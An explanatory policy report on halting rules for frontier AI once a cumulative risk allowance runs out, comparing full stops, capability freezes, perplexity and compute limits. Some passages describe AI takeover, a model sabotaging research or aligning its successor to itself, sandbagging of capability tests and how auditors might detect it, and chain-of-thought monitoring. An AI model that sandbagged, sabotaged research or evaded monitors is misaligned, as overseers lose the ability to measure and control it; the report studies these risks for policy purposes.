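# Halting rules for frontier AI when a cumulative risk allowance runs out

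## What a risk allowance is and what it means to exhaust one

A cumulative risk allowance is a fixed total of catastrophic risk that a developer, a country or the world agrees to take over a stated period while building advanced artificial intelligence. Every month of building and using the systems uses up some of the allowance. It is exhausted when the risk counted against it reaches the total, and a halting rule sets in advance what must happen then. Any risk taken after that point is called overshoot.

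The developers at issue train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Donald Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers.

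Most of the published calculations concern loss of control. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines the event to avoid as an irreversible AI takeover that leaves humanity disempowered and possibly extinct. The group admits that it is hard to say when such a takeover has occurred. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, may come well after governments have lost the power to intervene. An early marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own datacentre, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on. Anyone who sets an allowance has to define takeover first, because a 10 percent limit on its probability is meaningless without a definition.

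### Hazard, and how it adds up

The unit for risk over time is the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The sum of the monthly hazards is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is 1 − e^(−H). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the probability about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The gap between H and the probability is wide at high levels of risk, where a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.386.

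Suppose the allowance is 10 percent, an illustrative figure not taken from any proposal. Solving the formula for the cumulative hazard gives H = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If the whole sector's hazard is 1 percent a month, the allowance lasts about 10.5 months. If three developers each have a hazard of 1 percent a month, the sector's hazard is 3 percent a month and the allowance lasts about 3.5 months.

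Risk counts against the allowance when developers take it, whether or not harm follows. A month at 1 percent risk uses up 0.01 of the 0.105 allowance even if nothing goes wrong. If only actual harm counted, none of the allowance would be used until a catastrophe happened. Exhausting the allowance therefore means that the recorded risks have added up to the limit, and the models may be no more dangerous the day after that than the day before.

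When a developer must halt also depends on who holds the allowance. If one of the three developers cuts its hazard to 0.2 percent a month while the other two stay at 1 percent, a shared allowance lasts 4.8 months instead of 3.5, and the careful developer has to halt along with the others. If each developer held a third of the total as its own, the careful one could continue for about 17 months. A shared total limits the combined risk from all developers, which is what the public cares about, but it gives each company only a weak reason to be careful.

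These sums assume a constant hazard, which is convenient but probably wrong. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Using the AI Futures Project's example judgments, he assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one; a constant 1.20 would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.) Dividing 0.105 by the hazard at different points shows how much the allowance's duration depends on when it is used.

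| Hazard of the whole sector, per month | Where the rate comes from | How long a 10 percent allowance lasts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0047 | Gan's scenario, start of takeoff | 22 months |
| 0.01 | Illustration: 1 percent for the sector | 10.5 months |
| 0.03 | Illustration: three developers at 1 percent each | 3.5 months |
| 0.0492 | The limit Gan sets for three companies together | 2.1 months |
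| 1.20 | Gan's scenario, end of takeoff at full speed | Under 3 days |

On the rising path, Gan's equations imply that a 10 percent allowance would run out roughly ten months into the eighteen-month period, with more than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard still to come. Gan says his numbers show only what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and are not estimates. He also cites surveys of AI researchers with much lower median probabilities, of 5 to 10 percent. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent would expect a 10 percent allowance never to run out.

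### Allowances, ceilings and capability thresholds

A risk ceiling limits risk per unit of time. In an example from the AI Futures Project, each company would have to keep the existential risk it incurs below 1 percent per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would average their estimates.

The project gives the inputs and the result for that figure, from which the calculation can be reconstructed. It assumes that there are three frontier companies and that a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of takeover. It also assumes that regulation built on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) could reduce that chance to around 40 percent. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Dividing by three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095,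 or roughly 1 percent per company per month.

The 1 percent figure is rough for two reasons. First, it assumes that takeoff lasts 18 months, which is its length at full speed, and the regulation would presumably slow it down. If takeoff also used the extra year that the project thinks the United States could take before China caught up, the same 40 percent would be spread over 30 months and average 0.57 percent. Second, 1 percent is an average, and the project expects the early months to be safer than the late ones, so it would set the actual monthly maximum higher.

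The calculation derives a monthly rate from a total of 40 percent, but once the rate is the rule, the total no longer binds anyone. Three companies that each ran a risk of exactly 1 percent a month for five years would accumulate an H of 1.8, a probability of about 83 percent, without breaching a 1 percent monthly cap, because the cap limits how fast risk is added regardless of how much has already accumulated.

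Safety limits in other industries also mostly cap risk per unit of time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. More flying brings more expected crashes, but the hourly limit stays the same. That is reasonable where each extra hour carries passengers somewhere and society survives each crash. A monthly ceiling on AI risk can be defended in the same way, since people also benefit from each month of AI use. This defence is weaker where the harm is irreversible, because the probability that the event ever happens then matters most, and a monthly limit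 alone does not cap that probability.

In practice, companies use capability thresholds. These belong to a family of rules that Holden Karnofsky described as if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs more time to build them. In his main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model.

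METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies then published. OpenAI's policy, for instance, required safeguards before deployment for models that reached its "High" capability level, and during development for models that reached "Critical". But a capability threshold doesn't take time into account. A company can run a model just below the threshold for ten years, or run fifty such models, without getting any closer to it.

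An allowance differs from a monthly hazard limit and a capability threshold because it can run out. It limits cumulative hazard, which can grow but never fall because hazard is never negative. Better safeguards slow that growth but can't undo hazard from earlier months. Monthly hazard, by contrast, can fall, and a developer can respond to a capability threshold by adding a safeguard.

The vocabulary is not standard. *CENTRY* (2026), a technical proposal for monitoring AI risk, uses "risk budget" for a limit that applies at each instant and divides it between a system's datasets, hardware and models. That budget is a ceiling in the sense used here, because a system that stays within it can run indefinitely.

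There is a serious practical case for capability thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors consider risk limits more principled, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. That unreliability counts against both ceilings and allowances, and an allowance has the further weakness that every past error stays in the running total. If assessors estimate the hazard at half its true level each month, the true cumulative risk will be about 19 percent when the recorded total reaches 10 percent.

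### State hazard and step hazard

So far hazard has been a single number. Gan divides it into two parts, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The division matters because different responses to exhausting the allowance stop different parts of the hazard.

State hazard is the danger of having models of a given capability in use. It grows with time: the longer a model operates, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of building a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. It grows with the distance advanced, however long the advance takes. Gan writes the total hazard as

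λ = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and F′ the speed at which it is rising. The term h(F) is the state hazard at that capability, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both down.

If development stops, F′ is zero and the step term vanishes, but the state term remains for as long as the models are running. If development only slows, the same gain in capability takes more months, so more state hazard accumulates while the total step hazard stays the same. For example, if a stretch of development carries a cumulative hazard of 0.10, half from each source, halving the speed raises the total to 0.15, because the state hazard doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

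That leaves out whatever safety researchers learn in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard, so an early delay removes more risk than it adds. He fitted that number to the AI Futures Project's guess about what regulation could achieve. Whether slower development makes an allowance last longer or run out sooner therefore depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as he says, nobody has measured.

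Because the equation includes a safety term, developers can make a fixed allowance last longer by being safer. The scheme is therefore compatible with Amodei's (2026) argument, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI should not be pictured as a roll of the dice with some fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems.

### The parts of a halting rule

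Any halting rule has four parts: a trigger, a response, an authority that can order the response, and a condition for ending it. In Karnofsky's example, the trigger is a dangerous capability, the response is to withhold the model, and the response ends once the safeguards are in place. The authority may be the developer or a regulator, but it is easy to leave this part vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

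No government or developer appears to operate a cumulative risk allowance, judging by brief searches of the research literature and the news up to 1 December 2026. The newest proposals are thresholds and delays that keep no running total of risk. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on capability, with developers showing that their safeguards suffice before they build anything more powerful, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The same day, Amodei proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Business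 Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

The trigger for an allowance is simple to state, though not to measure. In the 10 percent example, it is the day the hazard counted against the allowance reaches 0.105. Resuming is more difficult. A developer over a ceiling can resume once its monthly risk is back under the limit, and one at a capability threshold can resume once the safeguards are ready. But waiting does not reduce the total counted against an allowance, and if models remain in use during the wait, their state hazard adds to it.

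## A full stop and the risk that remains after it

The simplest response to a spent allowance is a full stop, which ends all frontier training and capability research. It may or may not also end the use of existing models. The argument for it can be put in two premises:

Premise 1: The allowance was the most risk that the people who set it were willing to accept.

Premise 2: Further development adds risk.

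Conclusion: No further development may take place.

One objection to the first premise is that past risk is over. Suppose a 10 percent allowance runs out and no catastrophe has happened. On this view, if last month's 1 percent risk was worth taking, next month's should be too. But the same reasoning applies at every later date, so it removes the limit altogether. If a sector granted itself a new 10 percent allowance each time it used one up without a catastrophe, it would have about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten allowances without one.

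The objection also assumes that next month will be about as risky as last month. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the months left after a 10 percent allowance runs out carry a further 72 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer who ignored the risk already taken would still have a strong reason to stop at that point.

New information is a better reason to doubt Premise 1. If assessors discover that they overstated the hazard by a factor of two, the true cumulative hazard is about 0.053 instead of 0.105, and half the allowance is left. They should then correct the running total, and the limit can stay the same.

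Premise 2 holds for step hazard, which ends when development does, but not for state hazard, which continues as long as existing models run. Taken strictly, if no further risk is acceptable, then using the existing models isn't acceptable either, which is a stronger conclusion than most supporters of the argument want.

### The hazard left over after a stop

Suppose, for illustration, that the sector's hazard was 1 percent a month before the stop and that four fifths of it came from development. The stop then cuts the hazard to 0.2 percent a month. A year at that rate adds 12 × 0.002, or 0.024, to the cumulative hazard. If the rate instead starts at 0.2 percent and halves every six months, the total added after the stop never exceeds 0.002 × 6 / ln 2, or about 0.017.

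In an intermediate case based on Gan's figure, safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard each month, so the rate halves about every eight months.

| Hazard after the stop | Added in the first year | Added in ten years | Total probability of catastrophe after ten years, including the original 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 percent a month | 0.024 | 0.24 | 29 percent |
| Halves every eight months | 0.015 | 0.023 | 12.1 percent |
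| Halves every six months | 0.013 | 0.017 | 11.5 percent |

The three cases differ little after one year but widely after ten. At a constant hazard of 0.2 percent a month, existing models would use up a second 10 percent allowance in about four and a half years, even if no one trained a new model. A long stop therefore protects people much better if the hazard from existing models falls while it lasts.

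The risk that remains after a full stop might fall, because researchers would find faults in models that are no longer changing and companies would learn to monitor them better. But users would have more time to discover harmful uses, and thieves would have more time to steal the models. Engineers could also keep making the models more efficient, as the AI Futures Project expects during a pause, so that companies could run more copies on the same chips.

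A very strict stop could even keep the hazard high, because some safety research needs large amounts of computing power and a ban on all experiments would block it.

The total ends above 10 percent in every row. A rule meant to stay within the allowance would have to reserve part of it for the risk that remains after the stop, or also take existing models out of use.

### What a stop could cover

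A stop might cover five of a developer's activities. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Capability experiments are smaller runs that test new methods. Internal use is by the company's own staff and systems, increasingly to write code and do AI research, and public use is by customers.

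Pretraining, reinforcement learning and capability experiments mainly create step hazard, while public use creates state hazard. Internal use creates both. Models that help design their successors speed up development, and the AI Futures Project worries that a capable enough model could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself.

The halts companies announced in autumn 2026 were much narrower than a full stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The delay applies to pretraining. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei describes the measures as experiments,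 not permanent commitments.

OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. It had already built the model, so the halt could prevent state hazard from public use but not undo the step hazard of building it.

A ban on large training runs alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable, because better algorithms and data improve the models that can be trained with the same amount of computation every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes restricting research on algorithms as well as the scale of training, while letting people keep using existing AI. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

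The AI Futures Project has a simpler design for a single country. The government would require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. That would end frontier training and internal use at once, while companies would keep their revenue. The project thinks the United States could order this today with almost no preparation, though it sees the measure as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

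Companies could get around this design by generating training data in advance and storing it, or by paying an outside firm to produce data with their public models and then buying it back. To prevent the second, the project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. An international version put together in a hurry might be much cruder, with each country shutting down most of its AI chips for a time. That would also end much of the public's use of AI.

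### Permanence, lost benefits and overhang

A full stop under a cumulative allowance has no natural end, because the recorded total never falls. People who foresaw this would probably either refuse to adopt an allowance or set a very large one.

Supporters of a stop usually answer the charge that it would be permanent by attaching a condition for ending it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could take decades. They cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A halt with such a condition is temporary in principle, but a condition that nobody knows how to meet or test may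 make it permanent in practice.

A permanent ban would also do harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, each year of delay means many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also give up America's technological lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, they concede, but they think racing is worse. A stop that spares existing models would preserve the benefits people already get from AI, but would give up any cures that depend on better systems.

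More capable AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose, again only for illustration, that these catastrophes carry a hazard of 0.001 a year and that better AI would halve it. A one-year stop then gives up a reduction of 0.0005, while a year of development at 1 percent a month adds 0.12. So this objection is weak against a short stop unless the other dangers are nearly as large as the danger from AI.

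This argument has more force against a permanent stop, because the lost protection adds up every year, while the step hazard of building the better models comes only once. If building them adds a hazard of 0.05 and their own state hazard is negligible, the protection offsets that hazard after 100 years. If the hazard from other catastrophes is 0.01 a year, this takes ten years. Someone who expects AI development to be fairly safe and the rest of the century to be dangerous could reasonably reject a permanent ban for this reason.

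Amodei also argues that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. This matters most if some developers ignore the stop.

Overhang is the build-up of chips, data and algorithms during a stop that developers could use all at once when the stop ends. If a stop lasts three years and the stock of chips doubles every year, developers return with eight times the computing power. They could then make years' worth of capability gains in months. A fast restart would give researchers less time to learn from each intermediate model, so the later steps would be more dangerous.

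The AI Futures Project calls idle computing power "dry tinder" and fears that it could feed a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved. Its plan, *AI 2040*, therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to destroy the parties' computing power if the agreement collapses, so that nobody could gain by leaving and racing with a stockpile. The project considers this less important for a stop in one country, which would be shorter.

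Destroying chips would deal with only part of the overhang, because nobody can destroy a published algorithm. Restricting research during the stop, as Scher and colleagues propose, would help with the algorithmic part, but it would require much more intrusive rules.

Overhang also has to be weighed against what researchers learn while development is stopped. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks current models are very informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He is arguing for a slowdown, but the same reasoning makes a temporary stop more valuable now than it was in 2023. We can only guess how much a restart would gain from stockpiles and how much safety researchers would gain from the extra time.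 Overhang seems to me a reason to plan the restart carefully, but a weak reason to continue development after the allowance runs out.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The best-known US proposal for a stop is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

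The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to modify their own functions, deceive humans or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

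Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The sponsors describe superintelligence in two ways. Their summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both documents also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The difference could matter a great deal because, under the summary's wording, a company might already have been selling a banned product. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the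 day of the first announcement that the company's new model Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly equals human reasoning.

Neither the ban nor the pause in the bill depends on a risk total. The bill sets no condition for lifting the ban, and the pause ends when the department has its rules in place, whether or not the danger has fallen. The pause would be an incomplete response to a used-up risk allowance, because it would let development resume without anyone deciding that more risk was acceptable.

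The bill to ban artificial superintelligence had no number when Roll Call described it on 23 September. Some AI company employees endorsed it, but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That assessment predates the November midterm elections. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

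Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November. The non-profit ControlAI drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It also has slim prospects because it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He was rejecting a pause in general and did not discuss what should happen after an agreed allowance runs out.

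The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a long stop by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but expects catching up to take about a year, because Chinese companies now rely heavily on American algorithms and on training their models on the outputs of American ones. Either estimate leaves room for a stop of some months. Neither is a reason to oppose a stop that China joins, though verifying such a stop is a separate difficulty.

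thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blogger's reply to Amodei, presses this point. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and he asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. If the answer is no, then the benefits and the prospect of building AI safely have to carry the argument alone, and thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to succeed in building it safely.

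Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that this delay would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case cannot work because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Their objection is also a problem for risk allowances, which need numerical estimates of the same dangers.

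Amodei does accept one ground for stopping, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He does not say what level of risk would lead to that conclusion, and the company would make the judgement itself. Under an allowance, a developer would have to stop when its cumulative risk reached a total fixed in advance, even if its leaders still believed that they could build the next model safely.

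## Freezing capabilities at their current level

A capability freeze is a milder response to an exhausted allowance than a full stop. The rule fixes a level of capability, C*, on the day the allowance runs out, and after that day no developer may train or run a system that exceeds C*. Companies may go on using and selling the models they have. They may also train new ones, for example to build a cheaper model or replace a faulty one, as long as the new model is no more capable than the best existing one.

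A perfect freeze, like a full stop, ends the step hazard and keeps the state hazard from rising above its level at C*. But if true capability keeps rising while the chosen measure stays flat, the step hazard returns and the state hazard grows, and nobody counts either against the allowance.

The word "current" needs a definition too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has an internal model that went further in pretraining than GPT-6.2, which it already offers to customers. If C* is the level of the internal model, OpenAI may still release that model, and public use will add state hazard. If C* is the level of the best public model, OpenAI has to shelve the internal one. A rule covering several companies must also set either one level for all of them or a separate level for each. A single level lets the weaker companies catch up, which puts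 more models of the most dangerous kind into use. Separate levels protect the leader from competition, and the weaker companies would oppose them.

A freeze needs, above all, a measure of capability. People have proposed limits on test scores, on how well a model predicts text, on how much computing power companies use for research, and on which models they may use to help with that research. Each limit leaves a different way for capabilities to keep growing.

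### Test scores

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The project would show auditors the results of internal as well as public models, and would keep some tests private so that companies could not prepare for them. It would also give more weight to risky abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research. The project wants these scores mainly as a check on whether other limits are working. In a freeze, the score itself would be the limit, and no new model could score above today's best.

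A company that wanted to go beyond the freeze could train its model to underperform on tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A freeze makes this tempting because a low score lets the company keep the model. According to the project, auditors could probably catch it. They could fine-tune the model by training it briefly on the tested tasks, and a model that already had the skill would presumably recover it quickly. They could also have AI systems read all of the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to fail. Both checks require very deep access to the company.

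A company could also get around a freeze on an average score without sandbagging. With a simple average of ten tests, it could raise a model's hacking score by 18 points and let the other nine scores fall by 2 points each. The average would not change, so the freeze would permit the model. Separate limits for the most dangerous abilities would prevent this, but only for abilities that someone had thought to test.

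A freeze is also hard to time because developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. By the time a score shows that a model exceeds C*, the company has already incurred the step hazard of building it.

### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure taken from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process and that the other techniques mostly make use of it. People should therefore be able to use progress in prediction to judge when to expect new abilities.

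To get the score, a developer gives the model data that it did not see in training and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. With N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score L = 0, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

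OpenAI measures L on a fixed snapshot of its own internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities below come from The Free Press Journal's account of Pachocki's post, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

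| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37 percent | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40 percent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Above 45 percent | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 47 percent | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
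| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50 to 51 percent | Unknown |

The differences in score look small for such large changes in ability. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. This is a reason to freeze at today's score instead of a lower one, since researchers have had at least some time to see what a model at 0.76 can do.

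Pachocki proposes that rival companies agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One example of the progress he wants is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. His proposal is therefore a freeze with a condition for ending it, but PYMNTS reports that he set no first limit and no date. The proposal also leaves open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

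Perplexity has one advantage over test scores for enforcing a freeze, which is that engineers can watch it fall gradually during pretraining. A company could stop a training run as perplexity neared the limit, instead of finding out afterwards that the finished model was too capable.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Perplexity also does not capture advances made after pretraining, most importantly step-by-step reasoning.

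Apart from the problems with data, scores are hard to compare because companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. One company's model scores 0.91, the same as GPT-4, if the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens, while the other company's model scores 0.70 if the passage is cut into 1,300 tokens. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at 0.70. A company under a freeze could therefore make a better model look like an old one by switching to longer tokens.

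Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would close that loophole, but it would not fix the difference in data. Anthropic has presumably never trained its models on OpenAI's code, and OpenAI is unlikely to hand it over for testing. An outside body would need its own secret collection of text and code, and would have to make sure no company trained on it.

The unknown minimum matters because a freeze has to allow some margin for measurement error. L can't reach zero, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. Suppose the lowest possible score is 0.60. Then going from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four fifths. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. A margin that was harmless at GPT-4's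 level might later allow a much more capable model.

Better measurement could probably fix all of these problems, but it could not close the gap for reasoning. A model that reasons step by step before it answers can solve problems it would otherwise fail, while its perplexity stays the same. Zvi reads Pachocki's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the pretraining phase. A freeze on OpenAI's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

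Zvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. If Ord is right, perplexity tracked progress better than it seems to have, but the published numbers are a poor basis for a limit. Either way, a perplexity limit can freeze only pretraining.

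### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, is easier to count than intelligence. But a METR employee, in a personal comment quoted by Zvi, thinks perplexity is a much better guide for pacing than compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

The AI Futures Project's customers-only pause is the strictest rule on compute and comes close to a freeze, but stockpiled data and efficiency gains would still allow some progress.

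For the longer term, the project suggests requiring a company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for other uses. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research. The regulator would then not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the project considers very hard. A company that used the 25 percent to make its models more capable would be paying for research that all its competitors could use.

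The project would start the safety share at about 5 percent, so little would be lost even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would raise the share once it seemed to be producing more safety than capability. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the "outside customers" were real. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might replace these audits.

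These shares slow progress without freezing it. The project assumes in its modelling that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so in effect about 10 percent still goes to making models more capable. If a company used to spend half its compute on capabilities, the rule cuts that to a fifth of the earlier amount. But the rule limits only the share of compute, and companies keep buying chips. If a company's stock of chips doubles every year, 10 percent of it will equal the original half after about 2.3 years, before counting any gains in efficiency. Publication doesn't freeze capabilities either, because although it weakens the motive for capability research, it makes any published discovery available to the whole sector.

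The government could raise the minimums whenever tests showed that capability was rising, as the project recommends. If it raised them far enough, the shares would become a freeze, but that freeze would depend on those same test scores, which companies have reason to manipulate.

The project itself identifies a more awkward flaw, which is that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. People need that time late in the takeoff, when each step is more dangerous, so this is close to backwards for a risk allowance. In Gan's scenario, the hazard is hundreds of times higher at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning.

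### The models that may help with research

AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Limiting which models may help build new ones is therefore another way to hold capabilities down.

Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies could use a model for AI research only if its training finished some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anthropic has a similar rule with a much shorter wait, 14 days from the end of training, which covers only research on making later models more capable. Amodei, who recommends 60 to 90 days, says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

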